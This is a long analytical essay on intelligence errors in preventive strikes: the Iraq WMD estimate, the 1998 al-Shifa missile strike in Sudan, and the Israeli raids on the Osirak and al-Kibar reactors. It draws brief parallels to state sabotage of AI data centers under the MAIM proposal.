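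By then the decision to invade also had other causes. Pauly quotes President Bush telling an interviewer in April 2002, "I have made up my mind that Saddam needs to go." In July Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told the diplomat Richard Haass much the same, and Haass took her to mean war. By early 2003 tens of thousands of troops were in place, and the Pentagon said they could not stay at high readiness through the summer. Rice also told Bush that he had to follow through on his threat. The effort to make the threat believable had made it hard to call off the invasion when new evidence came in. In February an Iraqi official told Blix that war would come whatever Iraq did.

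### Bad analysis, political pressure or too much certainty

Both large American inquiries put most of the blame on the analysis. The Senate committee found that the main judgments were "either overstated or were not supported" by the underlying reports, according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). The WMD Commission added that the agencies had collected very little good intelligence. It thought analysts had begun with a reasonable hypothesis about Iraq but gradually stopped treating it as something that could be wrong. They demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and never seriously considered that Saddam might have destroyed them.

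The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment, and the analysts it interviewed all said the same. Their testimony is some evidence, but people don't always notice such influence and have reasons not to admit it. An Energy Department analyst who denied any political pressure still told the Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding its program. Another senior official described a climate in which analysts had come to think war was inevitable. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) concluded that the sudden change from earlier assessments to the 2002 NIE suggested undue influence but did not prove it.

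The timing counts against pressure as the main explanation. Curveball's reports were already raising the biological estimate in 2000, under President Clinton, and the CIA began arguing that the tubes were for centrifuges in 2001. Foreign intelligence services, which did not work for the White House, also believed that Iraq had WMD. Reexamining the evidence would have been most useful in late 2002, but it would also have been least welcome then, and pressure is a better explanation for why so few people did it.

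The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the inference was reasonable and that the agencies' fault was holding it with too much certainty. This seems right for chemical and biological weapons. Given Iraq's record, "probably has some" was a fair guess, and even the State Department's analysts did not formally dissent from it. Jervis's argument is less convincing for the nuclear program. In October 2002 the same analysts wrote that the available evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get the bomb. They believed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons, but they refused to guess when he might get one on the basis of activities they couldn't see. So at least one better estimate was possible at the time, and it was printed in the same document as the mistaken one.

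### Whether a better estimate would have prevented the war

Scholars still disagree about why the United States invaded. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a security school, which thinks the main motive was fear of Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it was to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, a more accurate estimate would have removed a justification for the invasion without changing the motive.

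An honest estimate might not have prevented the war even if the motive was fear. Debs and Monteiro, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, argue that the war's main aim was to prevent Iraq from getting nuclear weapons that the United States suspected it was developing. In their model, discussed earlier, a state may attack without proof if it fears a large enough shift in power. Suppose the administration thought the benefit of stopping a real program was four times the harm of a mistaken war. It would then have attacked at any probability above 20 percent, so an honest estimate that cut the probability from 90 percent to 40 would not have changed its decision.

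The sequence of events supports the same conclusion. Congress, not the administration, asked for the estimate, and only in September 2002, after Bush had apparently made up his mind. A better estimate would probably not have stopped the invasion by itself, but it could have made the war harder to sell to Congress, allied governments and the public, and Powell would have had much less to present at the UN. If several of these groups had objected, the administration might have waited for the inspectors to do more, though this is speculation.

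### When secrecy about AI looks like guilt

A Chinese AI company could easily face a problem much like Iraq's cheater's dilemma, in which hiding something and revealing it both make it look worse. Suppose the company has smuggled American chips to run a chatbot. If it hides them, American analysts may suspect a secret military project. If it reveals them, it admits to evading export controls, gives Washington a reason to tighten them, and makes its earlier statements look like lies. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 could have the same effect as the 1991 discovery, since officials who have been surprised once may assume that whatever they can't see is dangerous.

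Iraq had used nerve gas and lied to UN inspectors, so there was more reason to suspect it than there would be to suspect this company for keeping trade secrets, which is normal. But evidence about AI may be harder to check. An inspector could measure an aluminum tube and compare it with a rocket, but measuring chips would not show whether they were serving a chatbot or training a dangerous model, because the same chips can do both.

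In Pauly's account, Iraq's leaders held back because they expected punishment whether or not they told the truth. This suggests that a government that threatens sabotage unless a rival opens its data centers would have to persuade the rival that an honest answer, even an embarrassing one about smuggled chips, would make it safer.

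## The al-Shifa factory in Sudan, 1998

Four and a half years before it invaded Iraq, the United States attacked another suspected weapons site on much thinner evidence. On August 20, 1998, Navy ships fired cruise missiles at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The CIA believed that the factory was producing an ingredient of the nerve gas VX and that Osama bin Laden had a stake in it. The factory did make medicines. It is still disputed whether it also had anything to do with nerve gas, but no independent evidence has emerged that it did.

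### From the embassy bombings to the strike

On August 7, 1998, bin Laden's terrorist network, al-Qaeda, bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people and injuring about 5,000. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, CIA director George Tenet reported on August 8 that terrorist leaders were about to gather at a camp near Khowst in Afghanistan. President Clinton's senior advisers quickly agreed to attack the gathering, which the CIA expected on August 20.

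Clinton and his advisers argued longer about two targets in Sudan. One was a tannery they thought belonged to bin Laden. Clinton dropped it because he thought striking it would kill uninvolved people without doing bin Laden much harm. The other was al-Shifa, which stayed on the list because bin Laden might get nerve gas from it. A Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and bin Laden had reportedly talked of wanting a "Hiroshima". Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, told the 9/11 Commission that he had imagined sparing the factory and then seeing a nerve gas attack on the New York subway two weeks later.

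Two days before the embassy bombings, the staff of Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote that bin Laden "almost certainly has access to VX produced at a plant in Sudan". Senior State Department officials believed they had independently received a similar assessment. The Commission thinks both groups were probably relying on the same report, in which case their agreement was not additional evidence.

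Mary McCarthy, who was responsible for intelligence programs on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, told Berger on August 11 that the government would need "much better intelligence on this facility" before it seriously considered any options. Attorney General Janet Reno also had doubts, and later said she had felt that the "premise kept shifting". The strike went ahead nine days after McCarthy's warning.

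The deadline came from the meeting in Afghanistan, not from anything happening at the factory. In The Nation's *Close, But No Cigar*, Christopher Hitchens asked why there was a hurry, since nobody could pack up and move a chemical weapons plant in a day or so. He also asked whether Washington had raised the matter with Sudan's government. According to the 9/11 Commission, Sudan had invited American counterterrorism inspectors in February 1997, but the NSC dismissed its offers as mostly talk.

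Officials had some reason to act quickly. They had credible intelligence that other al-Qaeda plots were nearing completion, and a finished batch of nerve gas would be much easier to move than a factory. But no public evidence shows that al-Shifa was about to deliver a batch.

### One sample of soil

The main physical evidence was a soil sample a CIA operative had secretly collected. It tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical that forms near the end of one process for making VX. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reported that the CIA had supposedly collected the sample two months before the attack and analyzed it a month later. If so, the government had about a month to collect another sample before the attack.

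It isn't clear where the soil came from. An intelligence official said in August 1998 that it came from the plant's property, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. The 9/11 Commission says only that it came from near the factory, and a 2000 White House memo places it "adjacent to" the factory. EMPTA outside the fence could have leaked from a passing shipment or material stored nearby.

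Critics also objected to the CIA's use of only one laboratory and to the sample's chain of custody, the record of who had held it and when. Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, both former NSC staff members, answered them in The New York Review of Books in December 2001. They argued that spies can't meet courtroom standards, since an operative collecting soil alone can hardly prove that nobody tampered with it.

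That is a fair reply to a demand for legal proof, but it doesn't explain why the government acted on one sample. To use invented numbers, suppose 1 in 200 comparable factories makes EMPTA. Suppose also that a sample tests positive at 90 percent of the factories that make it and, because of contamination or laboratory error, at 1 percent of those that don't. One positive result would then mean only a 31 percent chance that the factory was making EMPTA. Testing a new sample at a different laboratory would raise that chance to about 98 percent if the result was positive and cut it to about 4 percent if it was negative. The CIA presumably had some reason to sample this factory in particular, so the starting probability may have been higher. But even if it were 1 in 20, one positive result would leave a 17 percent chance that the factory wasn't making EMPTA.

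The sample's age also casts doubt on the result. A European laboratory working for the factory's owner added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and found that less than 2 percent remained after five days. If the rest broke down at the same rate, less than a billionth would be left after a month. Cold or dry storage might have preserved the CIA's sample, so the experiment doesn't prove the result wrong. But it suggests that either the EMPTA had reached the soil very shortly before the operative collected it, or the laboratory that tested the CIA's sample had mistaken something else for EMPTA.

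There was also a dispute about whether EMPTA has innocent uses. The CIA said it had no commercial use anywhere in the world. According to the World Socialist Web Site (1998), a spokesman for the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning them, said limited quantities could have legitimate uses, such as killing fungus. Benjamin and Simon replied that nobody had refuted the CIA. They may be right, because a chemical can have a possible use without anyone selling it for that purpose. The CIA's case is weaker on whether the soil contained EMPTA and, if so, whether it came from al-Shifa.

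### Evidence that depended on the sample

The other evidence against al-Shifa was less independent of the soil sample than it appeared. In April 2000 Clinton asked whether the CIA had picked the wrong target in Sudan, after reading about its mistaken targeting of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Clarke and McCarthy (2000), in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, drafted an answer for Berger to send. They wrote that the intelligence agencies had judged al-Shifa to be part of Sudan's Military Industries Corporation, which oversaw the country's chemical weapons work and had received money from bin Laden. But the agencies had inferred the factory's tie to the corporation partly from the soil sample. An error in the sample would therefore also weaken the evidence for that tie and for one of the factory's links to bin Laden.

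A few reports linked bin Laden directly to the factory. A defector who had managed money for him said bin Laden had invested in it, and another source said he owned it. The factory's general manager lived in a house that bin Laden had once occupied.

American officials didn't know who owned the factory when they attacked it. Within three days they identified the owner as Salah Idris, a businessman. Unnamed officials then began telling reporters that Idris was bin Laden's front man, according to his complaint as summarized in the D.C. Circuit's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010). Clarke and McCarthy cite later intelligence reports to the same effect, along with a few sources who denied any link. The front-man theory could be true, but it also let officials keep their conclusion after learning that they had been wrong, or at least badly informed,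 about who owned the factory.

They also had reason to be wary of informants on Sudan. In *Disturbing New Details in Aftermath of U.S. Embassy Bombings*, a speech that drew on New York Times reporting, Republican congressman Whitfield (1998) said that in January 1996 the CIA had withdrawn more than 100 reports from one source as fabrications. American diplomats and spies had left Sudan only weeks earlier, so few people were there to check new claims.

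The alleged connection to Iraq rested partly on the same soil sample. Iraq was the only country that American officials knew had pursued the EMPTA route to VX, and they doubted that Sudan could manage it without help. They also had intelligence that al-Shifa's managers had met officials from Iraq's VX program. But the factory had a contract to supply Iraq with veterinary drugs under a UN program, which gave its managers an ordinary reason to meet Iraqi officials, though not necessarily those from the VX program. The UN said al-Shifa never delivered the drugs, which may look suspicious but may only mean that the deal fell through.

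### What people learned after the strike

The officials who recommended the strike didn't know that al-Shifa made medicines. Benjamin and Simon, who defend the decision, say that the CIA knew but that the information never reached Berger or the cabinet. Berger had been calling the factory simply a chemical plant. Idris's lawyers said it was Sudan's largest producer of medicines and made more than half of the medicines used in the country. The court accepted this for the sake of argument without testing it.

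Sudan let journalists walk through the ruins and asked the UN to investigate. The White House at first said it would consider cooperating, but the United States then opposed an investigation and would not let outside scientists test its soil sample. It also rejected former president Jimmy Carter's call for an inquiry (Acronym Institute, 1998). Investigators from the security firm Kroll Associates found no sign of secret activity or unusual security, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), though they were gathering evidence for Idris.

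Idris also paid for laboratory tests of samples from the site, which found neither EMPTA nor EMPA, the substance it breaks down into. The absence of EMPTA means little after so long, but the absence of EMPA is stronger evidence because Rouhi reports that it can probably last for years in soil. In a 2002 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Benjamin objected that firefighters' hoses and seasonal rain had washed the site before anyone took samples. The tests therefore count in the factory's favor, but they are not conclusive.

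James Risen reported in The New York Times in October 1999 that analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau had told their chief, Phyllis Oakley, that the evidence against the factory was inadequate. She asked them to check for intelligence they might have missed. They found none, and Oakley and her aides agreed that the case was weak.

After the strike, the Treasury Department froze about $24 million that Idris held in American bank accounts. He sued, and in May 1999 the department released the money instead of defending the freeze in court. The release helps his case a little, but a government may also concede a lawsuit to protect its sources, and Clarke and McCarthy were still repeating the allegations against him in their memo a year later.

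Idris and his company had less success in seeking compensation. They asked the Court of Federal Claims for $50 million and lost in 2003. In a separate suit begun in 2001, they asked another federal court for damages and a retraction. By the time the full D.C. Circuit heard the case, they had dropped the demand for money and wanted declarations that the government had defamed them and had broken international law by not compensating them. In June 2010 the court ruled against them because the claims raised a political question. It said judges may decide whether the government had legal authority to act, but not whether a military decision was wise. The court therefore never decided whether al-Shifa had made anything for nerve gas. A proposal in Congress for an official investigation had already died in committee.

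### The case for the strike

Clinton, Vice President Al Gore, Berger, Tenet and Clarke all told the 9/11 Commission that they still thought they had been right. William Cohen, the defense secretary in 1998, testified in 2004 that intelligence officials had assured them "it never gets better than this" for such a difficult target. Even McCarthy signed the April 2000 memo, which, according to the Commission, found the CIA's claim valid on balance. The memo also called the suspicions about the factory's activities "somewhat inferential" and the information incomplete but persuasive.

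Critics suspected that Clinton ordered the strike to distract the public from the Monica Lewinsky scandal. The 9/11 Commission found no reason to doubt his aides' testimony that they had considered only national security. It also noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment of the factory.

Benjamin and Simon's best new evidence came from Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member who testified at the embassy bombings trial in 2001. He said he had visited a building in Hilat Koko, another part of Khartoum, in 1993 or 1994, and that people there told him al-Qaeda was helping the Sudanese government make chemical weapons. If he was right, the US government's fear of a chemical weapons project in Khartoum was reasonable. But the building was a few miles from al-Shifa, which did not open until 1997. Benjamin and Simon admit that the United States may therefore have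 hit the wrong target, though they think it most plausible that both sites were involved.

I think a simpler explanation is at least as likely. Some weapons work took place elsewhere in Khartoum, and al-Shifa had no part in it. In that case, the United States destroyed a harmless factory (a false positive) and left the real site alone (a false negative). The strike also gave anyone working at the real site a good reason to move.

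The strike may also have made later action harder. The Commission thought that the doubtful evidence about al-Shifa, the strikes' failure to kill bin Laden and the partisan reaction had together probably influenced later decisions about using force against him. Berger said he had felt no such constraint.

### The harm from lost medicines

The missiles killed one person at the factory and wounded about ten. The loss of medicines may have killed far more, but nobody knows how many. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador to Sudan at the time, wrote in 2001 that several tens of thousands of deaths seemed "a reasonable guess". He based this guess on the factory's importance to a very poor country, not on a count of deaths or a comparison of death rates before and after the strike.

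Daum's figure may be too high. The factory had been open for only 13 months, so Sudan had recently managed without it, and the country could import replacements. On the other hand, al-Shifa may have driven other suppliers out of the market, and British press reports said its destruction had left Sudan without chloroquine, then the standard malaria drug. Even a short shortage could have killed many people. The range of plausible death tolls is so wide that Daum's figure shouldn't carry much weight.

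Human Rights Watch wrote in September 1998 that the strike had also delayed aid to areas where people were already starving, because relief agencies had evacuated American staff for fear of retaliation. Benjamin later denied that Sudan had blocked aid after the strike. Both accounts can be true, since agencies may suspend their work without anyone blocking it.

This harm affects how sure a government should be before it strikes. Suppose officials who didn't know the factory made medicines judged the benefit of stopping a real nerve gas project to be 100 times the harm of a mistaken strike. Under the rule for acting on uncertain warnings, they would strike if the chance of a real project was above about 1 percent. If the lost medicines added nine times as much harm as they had assumed a mistake would cause, the threshold would rise to about 10 percent, because patients would lose their medicines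 whether or not the factory also made EMPTA. Berger and the cabinet couldn't have made this adjustment, because nobody had told them about the medicines.

### If the target were a data center

"Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes MAIM, calls for states to distinguish destabilizing AI projects from consumer services, but al-Shifa shows that an intelligence agency can know about a site's civilian work while the people choosing targets do not. A minister might approve an attack on a "frontier AI facility" without learning that hospitals use it to read scans, and the agency might not know either. The United States took three days to identify al-Shifa's single owner, while a data center may rent its chips to hundreds of customers, some of whom change every week.

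Evidence about an AI project could also be ambiguous in roughly the same way as the EMPTA in the soil sample taken beside the factory. Suppose an agency intercepts a message linking a dangerous model to a particular data center. The company might be training the model there or only storing a backup, or the message might refer to a different building with a similar name.

A data center's owner could not easily clear itself by pointing to its ordinary users. Al-Shifa could in principle have made both malaria pills and EMPTA, and some chips in a data center can answer customers' questions while others train a secret model. After an attack, it might be even harder to establish what the data center had been doing. Investigators could take soil from al-Shifa's ruins, but a wrecked data center might contain little trace of what its chips had been computing. The owner could produce records stored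 elsewhere, but the attacker could call them forgeries.

Sabotaging an AI site by mistake might harm its users less than the al-Shifa strike harmed patients. A company with spare chips in another city could restore a chatbot within hours, while a destroyed stock of medicine takes weeks or months to replace. But the largest AI sites hold so much computing power that their owners may have nowhere to move all the work. To estimate the harm from a mistake, a government would have to know which services depended on the site and how quickly each could move, and it could not learn either from satellite pictures of cooling fans.

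## The reactors bombed in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Israel was right that the buildings it bombed in Iraq in June 1981 and in Syria in September 2007 housed nuclear reactors, whereas the United States may have been wrong about what the building at al-Shifa was. Iraq's reactor was open to international inspectors, while Syria had hidden its own in the desert. Identifying the reactors did not settle what each country wanted its reactor for, how soon it would become dangerous, or whether bombing it would make a nuclear weapon less likely.

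### What Osirak could produce

A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a state can separate out and make into a bomb. In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused, as Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), but agreed to supply Osirak (also spelled Osiraq), a research reactor that was much less efficient at making plutonium.

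Israel had good reason to doubt that Iraq wanted the reactor only for research. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, said publicly that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". The Iraqi physicist Khidhir Hamza wrote that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to break Iraq's treaty promises and build a bomb. But Hamza is a doubtful witness, because David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him, later concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate his experiences.

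Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could make differed by a factor of eight. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA (in 1983) | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists (in 1979) | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

The CIA thought Iraq could make 10 kilograms of plutonium a year by surrounding the reactor's core with extra uranium, but that inspectors or the French would probably notice. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, was more skeptical, estimating that even if Iraq evaded every inspection, it would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

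Evading inspection would have been difficult. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. To make plutonium for a single bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used much more fuel than research required, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it.

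Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who thought the inspections would fail. Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months after Iranian planes slightly damaged the site in 1980, and it could have hidden work between visits or used wartime blackouts to defeat cameras. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout the 1980 episode, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. I find Reiter more convincing about secret production, but inspectors can only report a violation, and stopping Iraq would have depended on France, which was earning money from the reactor.

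### Why Israel attacked

After the attack, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs" and that "another Holocaust" would have followed, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. For Begin, the gain from stopping a real threat (B in the strike rule) was so large that the dispute over whether the figure was 1 or 8 kilograms may hardly have mattered.

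Israel tried milder measures before bombing Iraq's reactor. Ford (2004), in *Israel's attack on Osiraq a model for future preventive strikes*, describes Israel's attempts to delay the reactor by diplomatic pressure. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a plant near Toulouse, damaging the reactor cores before France could ship them. They may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi program. This was something like MAIM's escalation ladder, and the early steps slowed Iraq's program but did not persuade Iraq to abandon it.

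On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor had not yet started, so there was little danger of spreading radioactive material. Begin defended the timing by saying that "later may be too late" (quoted in Malin 2009, *Using Military Force to Prevent Proliferation*). Once the reactor was running, it might have been too late to attack it safely, but there would still have been time to stop Iraq from building a bomb, which was at least months away by Israel's own estimate and years away by most others.

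### Whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb

Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Her article describes the effort before the attack as "both directionless and disorganized", according to USC Dornsife. In a policy brief on this research, International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for know-how that would be useful if it later acquired a better reactor for making plutonium. If so, Israel was right that Saddam was interested in a bomb but wrong about how Osirak would help him get one.

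Within months of the 1981 attack, Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a nuclear weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The attack probably does not explain all of this growth, since Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran, which would have made a bomb attractive anyway.

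The new program was much harder to detect. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the program continued elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse their factories and disguise sources of heat. Braut-Hegghammer warns that an attack can give outsiders a false sense of security. Something like this seems to have happened with Iraq, since foreign governments learned the size of the program only after the 1991 Gulf War.

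Defenders of the attack reply that it delayed Iraq's nuclear program at a critical time. Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official, argues that it set Iraq back just enough to keep Saddam from having a bomb in 1991, after which sanctions and inspections stopped him from ever getting one. Jeremy Tamsett points out that without Osirak, Iraq had to enrich uranium instead, which proved extremely difficult. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) note in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that France also refused to help Iraq's nuclear program after the raid.

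Braut-Hegghammer accepts part of this, agreeing that enrichment was a slower and harder route. Reiter accepts less, arguing that France might have tightened its terms anyway and that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even with plutonium, because its scientists had not solved several weapon design problems. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

Both sides may be right, but about different periods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the attack there was a 30 percent chance that Iraq would start a serious program in 1981 and finish a bomb in nine years. Suppose also that the attack made such a program certain, but by a harder route that would take 13 years. The attack would then have cut the chance of an Iraqi bomb by the end of 1990 from 30 percent to zero, but raised the chance of one by the end of 1994 from 30 percent to 100. This is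 why it matters so much that a war interrupted the program in 1991. Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait and provoke that war. Without the war, the attack might now be the standard example of a strike that backfired.

### The photographs from al-Kibar

The Syrian reactor was much better hidden. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American agencies gathered the evidence. In 2001 they obtained information about contacts between senior Syrian officials and North Koreans who worked on nuclear projects. By 2003 they thought the contacts were probably about something nuclear, but they didn't know what or where. In 2005 they heard of a joint project in eastern Syria, searched satellite pictures of the region, and found a large building near the Euphrates, close to al-Kibar.

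Analysts could learn very little from satellite pictures of the Syrian building. Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof to disguise its shape, and no cooling system, large power supply or heavy ventilation was visible. In the spring of 2007, intelligence agencies acquired dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building during construction. The pictures showed a steel-lined reactor vessel and an arrangement of vertical tubes much like that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls with those in the satellite pictures to make sure that the photographs were of the same building.

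Another photograph, taken in Syria, showed the head of North Korea's reactor fuel plant with the head of the Syrian Atomic Energy Commission. The officials added that only North Korea had built reactors of this kind in the past 35 years. A reporter pointed out that the basic design was British and had long been available, so Syria might have copied it. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why North Korean nuclear officials kept coming to Syria.

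### A reactor with no visible weapons program

US intelligence gave President Bush four judgments about al-Kibar, with different levels of confidence:

- Syria was building a nuclear reactor: high confidence
- Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade: high confidence
- North Koreans were helping to build this reactor: medium confidence, which rose after the attack
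- The reactor was meant to supply a weapons program: low confidence

The officials also believed the fourth judgment, which they reached by elimination. There were no power lines, so the reactor wasn't meant to produce electricity, and it was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had. The only use they could see for it was to make plutonium for a bomb. They considered whether Syria was making the plutonium for North Korea and decided it probably wasn't.

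But the intelligence agencies had not found the rest of a weapons program. There was no plant near al-Kibar for separating plutonium from used fuel, and an official agreed with a reporter that the project made no sense without one. Officials could not say where Syria would get its uranium, and they had nothing to report about work on a weapon design. The agencies had concluded that the reactor was for weapons by ruling out other purposes, so they could be wrong if they had overlooked one. They had been very wrong about Iraq five years earlier, and this time they rated the evidence for their conclusion as limited.

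I think this was good practice, because the agencies told Bush what they believed and which part of it they could least support. With Iraq's aluminum tubes, many analysts had inferred what Iraq meant to do with the tubes from what the tubes could do. Here the agencies kept capability and intent separate, as they did again in their disputed estimate on Iran later that year.

The public version left some of this out. On the day of the briefing, April 24, 2008, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) described the reactor as "not intended for peaceful purposes" and gave no confidence levels. It also cited Syria's efforts to bury the evidence as support for that conclusion. When a reporter asked at the briefing whether the low rating had changed since the attack, an official said it had not, but that Syria's behavior certainly didn't weaken the case. The cover-up was fairly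 weak evidence of a weapons program, because a treaty required Syria to declare any reactor, and it would have wanted to hide an undeclared one whatever its purpose.

### Why Bush declined and Israel went ahead

Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked Bush to bomb the reactor. In a memoir passage that Fuhrmann quotes, Bush wrote that the Air Force could have destroyed it easily, but that bombing a sovereign country "with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback". The low-confidence judgment would have made the bombing hard to justify publicly, especially after Iraq. Bush's officials instead considered combining diplomacy with a threat of force to make Syria dismantle the reactor or permanently disable it before it began operating.

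That plan would have given inspectors a chance to learn what the reactor was for. But the reactor was almost ready, and the plan would also have alerted Syria that its secret was out. By early August 2007, workers had finished the pipeline and pump house that would bring cooling water from the river. American officials thought Syria could start the reactor at any moment, though it probably needed weeks or months of testing first.

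Israel considered a Syrian nuclear capability a threat to its existence, and it destroyed the reactor on September 6, 2007, without asking for American approval. As in Iraq, the deadline concerned the reactor rather than a weapon. Syria would still have had to run the reactor, separate the plutonium and build a bomb. With no known separation plant, that would probably have taken years.

The United States and Israel had shared much of their intelligence, so they probably disagreed more about the stakes than about the facts. Suppose both thought there was a 75 percent chance that the reactor was for weapons. Under the strike rule, a government that expected the benefit of stopping a real program to be twice the harm of a mistaken strike would attack, because its threshold would be 33 percent. One that expected the harm to be four times the benefit would not, because its threshold would be 80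 percent. A state predicting whether a rival will attack therefore needs to know how the rival weighs these outcomes, as well as what intelligence it has.

### Silence, and what it cost the inspectors

Syria did not retaliate, and secrecy probably helped. The Bush administration briefed 22 members of Congress in September and October 2007 but said nothing in public for more than seven months. An official explained that confirming the story would have put Syria under great pressure to strike back, which could have started a wider war. Syria's denials also helped, because President Bashar al-Assad insisted that Israel had not hit a nuclear site and would have found it awkward to go to war while hiding what the building was.

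Silence also gave Syria time to destroy evidence. It removed equipment, some of it under tarpaulins or at night. On October 10 it blew up what was left, and by the end of the month it had covered the site with earth. The IAEA first visited in June 2008. The agency regretted in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) that nobody had given it the information in time and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

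The agency nevertheless concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The building's dimensions matched those of the Yongbyon reactor, and the pumps could have cooled a reactor of that size. Syria said that the building was for missiles and that the pumps supplied a water treatment plant, but no pipe had connected the pumps to the plant before the attack. Inspectors also found particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from Israeli munitions, which the agency thought improbable because of the particles' shape and distribution.

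The agency's finding supported the judgment that the Americans held with the most confidence, but the agency made no finding on the one they held with the least. It had too little information to assess three other sites allegedly connected to the reactor, so as of 2011 it remained possible that Israel had destroyed one part of a larger program. The IAEA's board then found Syria in breach of its obligations for not declaring the reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

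The 2007 attack appears to have delayed Syria more clearly than the 1981 attack delayed Iraq. A possible reason, according to Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief, is that a state with little nuclear industry may find it too expensive to start again, while one that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly and may become more determined. Syria had depended on North Korea for its reactor. The civil war that began in 2011 makes it impossible to know whether Assad would otherwise have tried again.

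### How often states have attacked nuclear programs

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps have studied attacks on nuclear programs. Their first study, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), covers 1941 to 2000 and includes attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. When they later examined whether attacks work, they counted 16 between 1942 and 2007. Most were wartime attacks, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's repeated bombing of the Iranian reactor at Bushehr. As of January 2012, they counted only two in peacetime, at Osirak in Iraq and al-Kibar in Syria.

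Governments have thought about attacking far more often than they have done it in peacetime. Fuhrmann's survey describes about ten cases in which they held back:

- In the early 1960s President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear program, and the options included Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons.
- In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African nuclear plant.
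- In the 1980s India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant, then called it off at the last minute.
- In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's program, but reached a diplomatic agreement instead.

Several of these programs were real, and China, Pakistan and North Korea all went on to build nuclear weapons. None of them has used those weapons in war. This suggests that governments can overestimate the harm from failing to stop a real program, though it doesn't prove that restraint was right.

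Fuhrmann and Kreps find that governments are much more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a state they have fought before, and that authoritarian states are more likely targets than democracies. In 2020 another team reran the statistical analysis with the original data and got the same result for past conflict, according to FORRT's entry on *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. This shows that the calculation was correct, but it doesn't test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified each case.

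With so few cases, the totals depend heavily on how attacks are classified. American missiles hit Iraqi nuclear sites in 1993 and 1998, but the count of two peacetime attacks presumably excludes these as part of a continuing conflict. Malin lists nine episodes while Fuhrmann and Kreps count 16 attacks, partly because he groups whole campaigns together. He records Osirak as destroyed by Israel, but also lists it among attacks that missed important targets because of poor intelligence. Either description can be defended, depending on whether the target is taken to be the reactor or Iraq's ability to build a bomb.

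The data omit attacks that governments considered and kept secret. They also omit cyberattacks and murders of scientists, which are closer to most proposals for sabotaging AI. Because the data cover only nuclear programs, they would exclude a strike on a medicine factory like al-Shifa and cannot be used to measure how often intelligence is wrong.

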